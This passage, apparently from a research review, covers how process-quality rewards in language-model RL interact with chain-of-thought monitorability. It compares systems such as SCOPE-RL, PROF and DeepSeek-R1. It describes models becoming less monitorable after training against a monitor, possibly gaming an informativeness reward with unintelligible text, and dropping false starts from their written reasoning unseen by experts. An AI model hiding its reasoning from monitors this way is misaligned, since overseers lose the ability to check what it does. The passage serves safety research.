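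A developer can also keep a measure of faithfulness out of the reward and use it only to check the result. The check remains independent only as long as nobody trains on it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests and the code for scoring them, so outside developers can now run such a check.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, kept the reward and the check separate in this way. They rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or any labels, and then tested the result with monitors. Monitorability improved in all three models that had become less monitorable after earlier training, including one that had been trained against a monitor. In models whose reasoning had not been damaged, the extra training also helped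 monitors predict unsafe responses. The separate test with monitors is essential because a model could, in principle, earn this reward with informative text that people can't understand.

### What existing systems score

The systems that combine checks with quality scores differ in how much of the model's writing the quality score covers:

| Text that the quality score covers | Systems |
|---|---|
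| The steps of the working | FAPO, PROF, SCOPE-RL, SophiaVL-R1, StructReward |
| A whole solution | HERO, H2R |
| A finished proof or a reply to the user | DeepSeekMath-V2, NVIDIA's olympiad system, RewardAgent, RLBFF |

PROF uses its score only to choose which rollouts to train on, so it puts less direct pressure on the written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1*'s helpfulness score covered only the final write-up, but its harmlessness score and its reward for keeping to one language also covered the chain of thought.

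Developers cannot always leave private reasoning unrewarded. Several of the smaller policies, including those in PROF and H2R, write a single text that serves as both the private reasoning and the write-up. Their developers would first have to train them to produce the two separately.

SCOPE-RL shows how a reasonable quality score can conflict with faithfulness. It lowers the reward for reversals, which are steps where a model abandons something it wrote earlier. A policy can avoid the penalty by making fewer false starts or by no longer writing them down. Either change would make the solution shorter and raise the share of useful steps. The experts who preferred SCOPE-RL's solutions could not tell which had happened.
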